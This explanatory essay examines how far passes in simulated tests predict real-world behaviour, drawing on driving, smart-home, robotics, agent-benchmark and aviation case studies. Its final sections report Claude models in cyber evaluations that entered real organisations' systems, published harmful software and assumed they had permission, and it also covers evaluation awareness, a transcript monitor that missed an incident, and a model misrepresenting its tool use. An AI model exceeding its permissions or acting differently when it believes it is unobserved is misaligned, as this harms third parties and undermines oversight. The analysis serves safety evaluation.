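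To remove this source of error, Fremont and colleagues took the actual timings from several track runs and simulated each run five more times. For four runs with good position data, they compared the car's real and simulated paths using the Skorokhod metric, which measures the largest deviation in space or time. The average deviations ranged from about 5 to 11, in metres or seconds. The largest margin of any simulated pass was 3.45 m, smaller than these average deviations, so no simulated pass could guarantee that the real car would pass. They also conclude that their simulator was not yet accurate enough to derive guarantees about the real car.

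Even the five identical simulations differed from one another, by about 1 to 4 on the same scale. The simulator is deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. Fremont and colleagues attribute the near miss in M3 to Apollo's planner, which alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. This switching can turn a tiny difference in timing into a different outcome, and repeating each simulated test might have revealed it. The software dates from January 2019, so the figures don't apply to today's cars.

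### Lights that were still on

With *false clearance risk*, engineers don't need an ε. Zhan, Li and colleagues define it, in a study of smart-home agents, as the probability that a property fails in the real deployment, given that it passed in simulation:

FCR = Pr(real run fails | simulated run passes).

Every real failure either goes with a failure in the matching simulated run or is a false clearance. Therefore

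Pr(real run fails) ≤ Pr(simulated run fails) + FCR.

FCR replaces the total variation distance δ in the earlier bound. Unlike δ, it concerns only the property of interest, and engineers can estimate it by running matched tests. The estimate applies only to the kind of situation they tested.

In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared simulated verdicts with real outcomes in a home with smart lamps. They ran the same trials in SimuHome, a public smart-home simulator, and on the real lamps. Each trial sent a command, such as switching a lamp off, waited for a set time and checked the result. In the main comparison, a fixed plan issued the commands instead of a language model, whose behavior could have differed between the simulator and the home.

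Zhan and colleagues used a camera to determine whether the lamp was on. Before each session, they tested the camera by comparing the median brightness of frames with the lamp on and off. They accepted the camera only if the two medians differed by at least 10 units and by at least 20 times the usual variation between frames. Without an accepted camera, the verdict was "abstain", which did not count as agreement. Several sessions failed such checks because of changes in camera exposure, strong midday sun or dusk.

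The simulator passed all 240 trials on every property. The real lamps did not:

| Property | What has to be true | Real failures in 240 trials |
|---|---|---:|
| Completion | The new state is in place when the command returns as completed | 240 |
| Reported state | After the waiting time, the software lists the new state | 20 |
| Observable effect | After the waiting time, the camera sees the new state | 42 |
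| Settled state | Once everything has come to rest, the lamp is in the right state | 0 |

A single command can pass some checks and fail others. Suppose it tells a lamp to switch off, and the lamp is checked 0.1 s later. The command returns while the software still lists the lamp as on, so completion fails. At 0.1 s the software lists the lamp as off, so the reported state passes, but the lamp is still glowing, so the observable effect fails. A moment later the lamp is dark, and the settled state passes. In a pilot experiment, the camera showed the lamp still on in all five such test trials, although the software usually listed it as off.

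All 42 observable failures followed commands to switch off and occurred at waiting times of up to 0.25 s, probably because the lamps dim gradually. All 20 failures of reported state occurred at the shortest waiting time, 0.05 s.

In a proof about a home agent, each of the four properties would be a different assumption about the environment. The assumption that the lamp eventually goes out is consistent with all 240 trials. Ferrando and colleagues use a kind of *cause* constraint that requires the new percept to arrive before the agent's next action. Such a constraint could fail whenever the agent acts within 50 milliseconds. The agent's designers therefore need to know which of the four assumptions their proof uses before they can tell whether a pass in simulation supports it.

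The 42 failures are 17.5% of the trials, but this is not an estimate of how often lamps fail in daily use. Zhan and colleagues chose the waiting times, and longer ones would have led to fewer failures. The simulator passed every trial, so its verdicts could not help predict which ones would fail. A quarter of a second of extra light is harmless. A wrong report could matter more in a routine they mention that cuts the power to a heater when the car leaves, but they did not test a heater.

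Some percepts in the same home were wrong for much longer. When someone switched on the television without using the home's software, the software kept reporting the old state, in two cases for roughly 160 seconds or more. A door sensor recorded 85 changes while somebody opened and closed the door 20 times, which should have produced 40. An agent that counted people by door movements would overcount by about a factor of two.

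### Forecasting false clearances

Zhan and colleagues also tried to predict which passes would fail. They used 586 trials from nine calibration sessions to compute a failure rate for each combination of property, direction (on or off) or stage, and path from command to device. With k failures in n trials, the forecast is (k + ½)/(n + 1), so 42 failures in 240 trials give 17.6%, and no failures in 240 trials give 0.2%. They then froze these rates, which they call a risk profile.

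They tested the profile on a door sensor that switches a lamp, a path they had previously measured only with virtual devices. The passes came from the home's own software running with virtual devices rather than from SimuHome, so this part of the study isn't strictly about a simulator's verdicts. In the first round, which had 36 trials in three sessions under natural light, the camera recorded 7 failures. In the second, which had 96 trials in eight sessions with curtains controlling the light, it recorded 31 failures. The lamp never settled in the wrong state in either round.

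The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, so lower is better:

| Forecast | First round | Second round |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trust the pass (always 1% risk) | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Failure rate by path and waiting time only | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| Lookup of each device's past delays | 0.164 | 0.034 |
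| Risk profile | 0.111 | 0.088 |

The profile beat the forecast based on path and waiting time in all eleven sessions, but that forecast was easy to beat. Forecasting the overall share of failures for every trial would have scored 0.157 and 0.219. The eight sessions of the second round are also weaker evidence than eight independent wins, because they took place on one day and six of them had identical outcomes in all twelve trials.

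The simple lookup did much better than the profile in seven of the eight second-round sessions. It stores how long each device took for each action, which works very well as long as nothing changes. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the profile would do better when conditions change. The first-round results give this some support, but three sessions were too few to establish it. The lookup is probably the better starting point for a home whose devices stay the same.

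Adding a second public smart-home simulator, S5-HES, did not help. It advances in steps of 0.1 s, so it can't evaluate a check after 0.05 s. Zhan and colleagues compared both simulators on 160 of the stored lamp trials. In the 120 trials that both could evaluate, they always agreed, and both passed the same 21 observable failures. If engineers accept a pass only when both simulators agree, false clearance risk falls from 30 in 160 (18.75%) to 21 in 120 (17.5%), but only because S5-HES gives no verdict on a quarter of the trials. Agreement between two simulators is evidence only if they could have disagreed, and these two apparently both assumed that the lamp responds in time.

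Live language-model agents are harder to compare, because a pair of runs is comparable only if the agent does the same thing in both. One agent, which plans first and then acts, matched the intended scenario in all 32 physical trials. Its results showed the same pattern as the fixed plan's, with 12 observable failures, 4 failures of reported state and no failures of the settled state. A second agent, which decides step by step, matched in only 23 of 32 trials, too few for Zhan and colleagues to accept the comparison. After they switched the same program to another language model and provider, it matched every time in later simulated tests, but they could not tell which of these changes made the difference.

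The forecasts come from one home and one kind of path, and the trials involved mostly lamps. Zhan and colleagues repeated the basic comparison in an office (120 trials) and a second home (80 trials) and found no false clearance for completion, reported state or settled state. At both sites, the software for the lamp relays changes the listed state only after the device has confirmed the command, so in these trials the listed state could not change before the device did. However, they also measured some reports at the second home that came 50 to 500 milliseconds before the device changed. How the software reports state therefore matters more than the site, and engineers elsewhere can check this for their own devices. The cameras at both sites were too slow to judge the first second, so nobody knows whether lamps there were still on when the simulator would have passed them.

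### Simulators learned from video

SimuHome is a program that people wrote and can inspect. Some developers now test driving and robot software in *world models*, which learn from recordings to generate video of what would happen next. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, argue that such a simulator needs validation before anyone counts its verdicts as evidence. They propose five levels:

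- L0: the generated video looks realistic.
- L1: the simulated world responds to the agent's actions, and different actions lead to different results.
- L2: within declared conditions and for a declared length of time, the responses match the real world, and the simulator refuses other cases.
- L3: engineers can tell whether a failure comes from the simulator or from the agent under test.
- L4: within the declared conditions, good results in simulation predict good results in reality.

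Recordings mostly show ordinary driving, so a model trained on them may have had no examples of a driver swerving. If the agent under test swerves, the model has to extrapolate what happens next, and the video it generates can look realistic even if that prediction is wrong.

Oefinger and colleagues measured the lower levels for two driving models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025), on 400 clips each. Vista scored better on a standard measure of video quality (151 against 159, where lower is better). But the car in Epona's video carried out the commanded manoeuvre in 54% of cases and the car in Vista's in 33%, with 12.5% expected by chance. The average distance from the commanded path stayed within half a lane's width for 3.2 s in Epona and 1.6 s in Vista. A car that brakes from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² takes 4 s to stop, so neither model would stay within this limit for the whole stop.

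Two models are enough to show that high video quality doesn't guarantee that a model follows commands, but too few to show how often a model does one without the other. The measurements also compare the video with the command, not with a real car's response, so they don't fully establish L2. Oefinger and colleagues did not attempt L4, which needs real outcomes that the models can't provide.

L4, as they define it, requires a measured correlation between simulated and real results, but a high correlation doesn't mean that the success rates match. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) compared five control programs for a robot arm on the same 45 layouts in simulation and on a real robot. The programs ranked in the same order in both, giving a rank correlation of 1.00, but every program succeeded more often in simulation. A developer can rely on such a simulator to pick the best program, but not to check that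 a program succeeds in at least 90% of real cases, because a simulated 92% may correspond to a much lower real rate.

### Language models before and after release

Even when an agent works only with software, the tools it calls can behave differently in use than in a test. In *AgentRobustBench* (2026), first titled *When Simulation Lies*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues point out that the usual tests of tool-using agents assume clear requests and tools that always work. They took 199 tasks from five such tests and added 22 kinds of disturbance, each based on a reported software problem or a published study. In one report, an agent waited forever for a slow tool because its software set no time limit by default.

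Across 21 models, the average losses were very uneven:

| Disturbance | Example | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---:|
| Wording | A typing error in the request | Under 5 points |
| Choice of tools | A second tool with the same name | 10–20 points |
| Information for choosing a tool | A misleading description or name | About 40 points |
| Execution | The first call returns a time-out or an error | About 30 points |

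Larger models were not reliably better. Misleading information lowered one family's score by 43 points at 8 billion parameters and by 51 points at 32 billion. The largest open models tested had 32 billion parameters, and the one closed model was OpenAI's o4-mini, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest current systems.

Zhou and colleagues compare two tests, though they call the difference a gap between simulation and reality. They insert an execution error into every task of the relevant kind. In a deployment where 1% of first calls fail, a 30-point drop in accuracy on those cases would lower overall accuracy by only 0.3 points. The study shows how an agent reacts when an assumption about its tools is false. How often that assumption is false, and so how often a pass on the clean test would mislead, depends on the deployment.

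They also trained a small model on disturbed tasks that did not include execution errors. Training still reduced the performance drop caused by such errors from 31.5 to 23.1 points, mainly because the trained model retried where the original had given up. An agent that retries can work under a weaker assumption, such as that at least one of the first two calls succeeds.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) compare forecasts of how often a model will misbehave with what it does after release. They take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and let the new model write the next reply. Another model then judges whether the reply belongs to one of 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of tools. Their forecast is the share of replies that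 do. After the release, they judge the new model's real conversations in the same way. In total they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

The forecasts correctly predicted whether a category's real rate would rise or fall in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual test, which is made of prompts that had previously caused trouble. These figures cover only categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and for which both methods gave a forecast. Forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

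However, assuming that each category's rate would stay the same from one model to the next worked about as well on average. Williams and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that their method would beat this assumption. For GPT-5.4, it did so in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. The method did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. Developers don't know beforehand which categories will change, so they can't use the simulation only where it helps.

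The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. If OpenAI had set a limit of 10 per 100,000, GPT-5.4 would have passed in simulation but exceeded the limit in real use.

Williams and colleagues traced such errors with a third measurement, in which GPT-5.4 answered its own users' conversations again in the test environment. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference from its real rate must come from the test environment, while any difference from the forecast must come from changes in what users asked. The test environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect test environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about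 2.5. The researchers suspect that the test environment's errors came from a difference in the software that generated the replies, which they say they have since corrected.

Tools are harder to reproduce, because a test must not send real messages or change real files. For coding agents inside OpenAI, Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses, with access to the original run and a copy of the code. A third model tried to pick the real continuation out of a pair and was wrong 49.5% of the time, which is close to guessing. When the imitating model lacked this access, the third model was wrong only 11.6% of the time. A realistic simulation can still lead to the wrong verdict, as with the driving videos, but here the estimated rates of misbehaviour were also similar to the real ones when the same model generated both sets of runs.

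The study leaves out business customers, API traffic and conversations with attached files. It simulates one reply at a time, so it doesn't cover how users react to a new model over a long exchange. Like any random sample, it can miss very rare failures. OpenAI also ran the test on its own models with its own judging software. Outsiders can repeat a weaker version with public conversations, but its average error was a factor of 2.44 instead of 1.75.

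### Which results are comparable

The six studies put different things side by side:

| Study | Comparison with reality | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues | 15 track runs of tests that passed in simulation | 1 unsafe |
| Zhan and colleagues | 240 lamp trials that passed in simulation | 0 to 240 failures, depending on the property |
| Williams and colleagues | Forecast and real rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour | Usually within a factor of 2 to 5, once wrong by a factor of 21 |
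| *SO-101 Bench* | Success rates of five programs on 45 layouts | Same ranking, all rates higher in simulation |
| Oefinger and colleagues | None for verdicts | Better video, worse response to commands |
| Zhou and colleagues | None, since the faults are artificial | Losses from under 5 to about 40 points |

The studies agree that indirect signs of a good simulator can mislead. Realistic video, a correct ranking and agreement with a second simulator each occurred alongside a weakness that mattered for the verdict. The largest errors in the lamp study came from a lamp's delay, and those in the conversation study came from differences in the test software, rather than from the agent's decisions.

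The studies differ on whether simulators are too optimistic. The robot arm did worse in reality than in simulation every time. On the test track, the car kept further from the pedestrian than it had in simulation in 17 of 23 runs, so the simulator was usually too pessimistic. But the simulator had also cleared the test that led to a near miss. An engineer therefore can't rule out that a simulator has cleared an unsafe test from its average error alone.

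Only the track and lamp studies provide enough data to calculate a false clearance rate for individual runs. Their rates, 6.7% (1 in 15) for the track and 17.5% (42 in 240) for the lamp, are not comparable because neither set of tests is a random sample of ordinary use. Fremont and colleagues deliberately included tests close to failure, and Zhan and colleagues deliberately included very short waiting times. With only 15 runs, the track rate also has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 32%, even if one treats repeated runs of the same test as independent.

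The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21, but the event is rare, so the difference was only 33.5 cases per 100,000 replies, or 0.03 percentage points. This error adds little to the bound on the probability of a real failure, because the bound adds differences in probability. The error matters a great deal, however, if the requirement is itself a limit of a few cases per 100,000.

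## Failures caused by a false assumption about the environment or the agent

Researchers designed the comparisons between simulated and real results as tests, whereas accident investigators start from a system that failed in use and work back to the false assumption.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board traced the loss to software reused from Ariane 4. The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement and sends this data to the main computer, which steers the rocket.

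One instruction converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Engineers had looked for conversions that could overflow and found seven variables at risk. They protected four but left the other three, including this one, unprotected because they wanted to limit the computer's workload to 80% and had concluded that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin.

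The conclusion was correct for Ariane 4, because its trajectory cannot produce a value above the limit in the first 40 seconds. But Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the value passed the limit and the conversion failed.

The calculation no longer served a purpose when it failed, and it would have stopped automatically about ten seconds later. It aligns the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it continued into the flight so that a late halt in the countdown would not require a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. Ariane 4's launch team used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the engineers kept it so that both rockets would have the same software.

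The overflow destroyed the rocket only because of how the other parts reacted. The specification required the unit to shut down after any software error, because its writers expected random hardware faults, which a back-up unit can cover. If two units fail independently with a probability of one in 1,000 each, the probability that both fail is one in a million. But Ariane's back-up unit ran the same software on the same flight, so the same error had shut it down 0.05 seconds earlier.

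The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern over the intact interface, and the main computer interpreted it as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to their extreme position to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

The unit had passed rigorous tests of its resistance to environmental stress, but nobody had tested it with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of its specification. Engineers did simulate complete flights. They had planned to include the real units, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead. They gave several reasons, including that the units were already considered qualified and that the test signals would be too imprecise. The Board considers these arguments technically valid, but thinks it would have been better to include the real unit, even if that made the simulation less precise.

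After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software on a computer with the recorded trajectory and reproduced the whole failure. A ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed it before the flight. A model checker would also have reported the overflow if it allowed any horizontal velocity, but not if it was restricted to the velocities of Ariane 4. The Board therefore recommends identifying every implicit assumption the code makes about the values it receives.

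### Lufthansa flight 2904

An aircraft's braking system needs to know whether the aircraft is on the ground, because ground spoilers and reverse thrust are dangerous in the air. (Spoilers are panels on the wings that reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway.) The Airbus A320 that landed in Warsaw on 14 September 1993 inferred this from its landing gear:

- The spoilers extended if the shock absorbers of both main landing gears were compressed, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots.
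- Reverse thrust required both shock absorbers to be compressed.

Compressing one shock absorber took a load of at least 6,300 kg. The pilots could not override these conditions.

The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw reconstructed the landing from the flight recorders in its *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994). The pilots had heard warnings of sudden wind changes and approached about 20 knots faster than normal. They also banked to the right against the crosswind, so the right gear touched down first.

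| Time after first contact | Distance from start of runway | Event |
|---:|---:|---|
| 0 s | 770 m | Right main gear touches the runway |
| 4 s | 1,113 m | Pilots select full reverse thrust, without effect |
| 9 s | 1,525 m | Left shock absorber is compressed |
| 11 s | 1,680 m | Spoilers are fully extended |
| 14 s | 1,900 m | Reverse thrust reaches its full level |
| 31 s | 2,800 m | Aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |

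The aircraft hit an embankment 90 m further on and caught fire. One pilot and one passenger died.

The logic assumed that the landing-gear signals are present if and only if the aircraft is on the ground. Protection in flight requires only that the aircraft be on the ground whenever the signals are present. Stopping depends on the converse, that the signals arrive promptly once the aircraft is on the ground. In Warsaw, the aircraft was on the ground for nine seconds before they arrived.

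The aircraft weighed about 58,900 kg, so even with the load spread equally, its wings had to stop carrying at least a fifth of its weight before both shock absorbers could register the ground. This prolonged the delay, because the spoilers that would have reduced the lift could not deploy until it had already fallen. The wheel-speed condition evidently did not hold on both sides either. The runway was covered with water, and the Main Commission believes the aircraft was aquaplaning, probably from the start.

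By a rough calculation, the aircraft would have stopped about 100 m before the end of the runway if it had braked as effectively from first contact as it did after the delay. When the left gear registered, nine seconds after first contact, the aircraft was moving at 154 knots. At the average deceleration it achieved, it needed about 1,585 m from that point to stop, about 310 m more than remained. Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, and the aircraft was moving at 170 knots at first contact, so it would have needed about 1,585 × (170/154)² ≈ 1,930 m from there.

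This thin margin partly explains why the Commission names the crew's decisions as the cause and the design as a factor that affected their actions. The tower's last wind report, 160° at 25 km/h, implied a headwind of about 9 knots, but the aircraft had a tailwind of 18 knots at touchdown, well over its limit of 10. The cockpit displays showed the tailwind, but the pilots did not react, although they could still have broken off the landing.

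Normal service is a poor test of the logic. This aircraft had completed 6,721 flights. Even if both shock absorbers had responded promptly on every landing, the rule of 3/n would only have given an upper bound on delayed responses of about one in 2,200 landings, and only for a similar mix of weather. A simulated landing with a gentle touchdown on one side, high speed and a wet runway would have been a much better test.

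In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin found that translating the crew manual's account of the brakes into logical diagrams helps to identify ambiguities and gaps. The accident report is also ambiguous, because it ties the wheel brakes to a wheel speed of 72 knots in one place and states in another that this condition does not apply to them.

The Commission recommended that Airbus analyse whether pilots could have an emergency override. An override would reduce the dependence on the signals, but a pilot could use it by mistake in the air.

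### A test network connected to the internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes tests that relied on a false assumption about the test environment. Claude language models had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that had built the test environment.

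Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and obtained data from its database.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public software library. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used what it obtained to enter a security company's systems.
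- An unreleased research model entered one company's systems, but stopped when it concluded that they were real.

The evidence for isolation was the intended configuration, which neither company had checked thoroughly enough. Testing every possible connection before the first run could have exposed the error, and monitoring the runs live could have revealed it sooner. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident on 21 July.

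OpenAI's case involved a different assumption. Its environment was meant to be sealed, but its models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, so checking for connections left open by mistake would not have been enough. In a third case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute in August, the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. The false assumption was about what the model would do with that access.

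According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the test environment's isolation before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. It also asks them to confirm that the task can be solved, because agents that cannot reach their target often look for other ways to finish the task.

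Another change is to replace the instruction "You do not have internet access" with "You should not access the internet," a requirement on the agent that applies whether or not a connection exists. The original wording is a claim about the environment, and if it is false, the model reasons from a false premise.

A fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, shows why solvability matters. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so failed because of another configuration error. Anthropic reported in September that the model tried to give up seven more times and, between attempts, entered the systems of an uninvolved third party. The testers had assumed that a model could stop if it tried to.

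### Why these reports give no failure rate

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no further cases of similar severity. The total was then seven runs, or about one in 69 million, so the apparent rate fell by a factor of nearly 3,000 even though the number of known incidents had risen. Neither figure is the probability that a model attacks real systems when a test environment is wrongly connected to the internet. Estimating that probability would require counting the runs in which a model had such a connection and could have misused it.

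The number of incidents is also uncertain, because it depends on what people notice. The first search missed a whole set of transcripts from runs with internet access. In aviation, if the spoilers extend nine seconds late but the runway is long enough, the landing may never lead to an investigation. Accident reports therefore leave out most runs in which an assumption failed harmlessly.

These incidents are much better evidence of how a failure happened. The evidence is strongest for Ariane, where investigators recovered both units and reproduced the error. The same software on the same trajectory would have failed again on the next flight, so the repair was justified without a failure rate. The explanation of the Claude incidents is less certain, and Anthropic has already revised it once.

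### An agent that distinguishes tests from use

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the configuration error, because the models had described the real systems as part of the exercise. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said. It now also faults the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing and for being willing to risk harm to complete a task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate independently.

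The revision matters for simulated tests of any agent, because such tests support a conclusion about the world only if the agent acts in the simulator as it would outside. A cruise control with four percepts has little information for distinguishing the simulator from the real world, but a language model reads a great deal of text, and any detail in it may be a clue. Mythos 5 treated even the date, 2026, as evidence that its surroundings were staged.

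Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet by showing fresh copies of the model the outputs from the incident, one at a time. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. In the original run, the model's written reasoning clearly identified evidence of real systems in only about 1% of its steps.

Anthropic then restarted the models from points in the original runs, changed the evidence in front of them and recorded what they did:

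| Model and change | Share of restarts with actions against the real target |
|---|---:|
| Mythos 5, no change | about 45% |
| Mythos 5, stronger evidence that the target is real | about 45% |
| Opus 4.7, no change | 69% |
| Opus 4.7, record showing a long-established real business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7, notice on the system that access is not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7, instruction from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

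With the stronger evidence, Mythos 5 said the target might be real in 88% of restarts, up from about 11%, but it acted no differently. Only an unambiguous statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by the original route. Opus 4.7 usually acknowledged that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. Recognizing the target as real had little effect on what Opus 4.7 did, but clear information about permission changed its actions greatly.

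The research model that stopped probably did so by luck. When Anthropic restarted it from the point where it had stopped, it backed away only about 5% of the time.

The restarted models in these experiments could see earlier steps of the run, which may have encouraged them to continue. When a restart ran for several steps, another Claude model imitated the systems' responses. Language models also graded the results. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the percentages.

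Anthropic also rebuilt the situation as a complete simulation, with a realistic imitation of the internet. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved similarly in roughly 30%. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world.

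The difficulty can be written as a formula. Let r be the share of simulated runs that an agent takes to be simulated. Let f_s be its failure rate in those runs and f_w its failure rate when it takes its surroundings to be real. The failure rate in the simulator is then

r·f_s + (1 − r)·f_w.

If the agent always recognises real use as real and behaves there as it does in unrecognised tests, its failure rate in use is f_w. Suppose it recognises 90% of simulated tests (r = 90%). An agent that never fails in recognised tests but fails in 10% of other runs has a failure rate of 1% in simulation and 10% in use. An agent that fails in 30% of recognised tests, because it considers them harmless, but never fails in other runs has a failure rate of 27% in simulation and zero in use. Recognition can make an agent look safer or more dangerous than it is. If r is 100%, the tests provide no information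 about f_w, however many there are.

One remedy is to reduce r by making simulations harder to recognise. Anthropic's imitation of the internet did not achieve this reliably. OpenAI's simulations of its own coding agents came closer, but they relied on records of the real runs and a copy of the code. Nobody can copy the whole internet for a cybersecurity test.

A proof that covers every permitted input avoids the problem, because an agent infers things about its surroundings only from its percepts, and the proof covers every sequence of them. Suppose someone adds a rule that makes the cruise control ignore `safe` after a pattern of percepts that occurs on real roads but never in the simulator. Ten thousand simulated runs would pass, but the model checker AJPF would generate the pattern along with all the others and report that the car can accelerate without believing `safe`.

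This works only if the environment assumptions allow the pattern and the agent has no other source of information, such as the processor's speed. No such proof exists for the Claude models, so Anthropic depends on tests and monitoring. It found that its new monitors, which can block actions during a run, would reliably have caught behaviour like that in the incidents. But a monitor that examined transcripts afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Like Ariane's back-up unit, the monitor failed for the same reason as the system it was meant to protect. A layer that checks only actions, like the one Kekatos and colleagues built for military planning agents, cannot fail in this way because it never reads the agent's reasoning.
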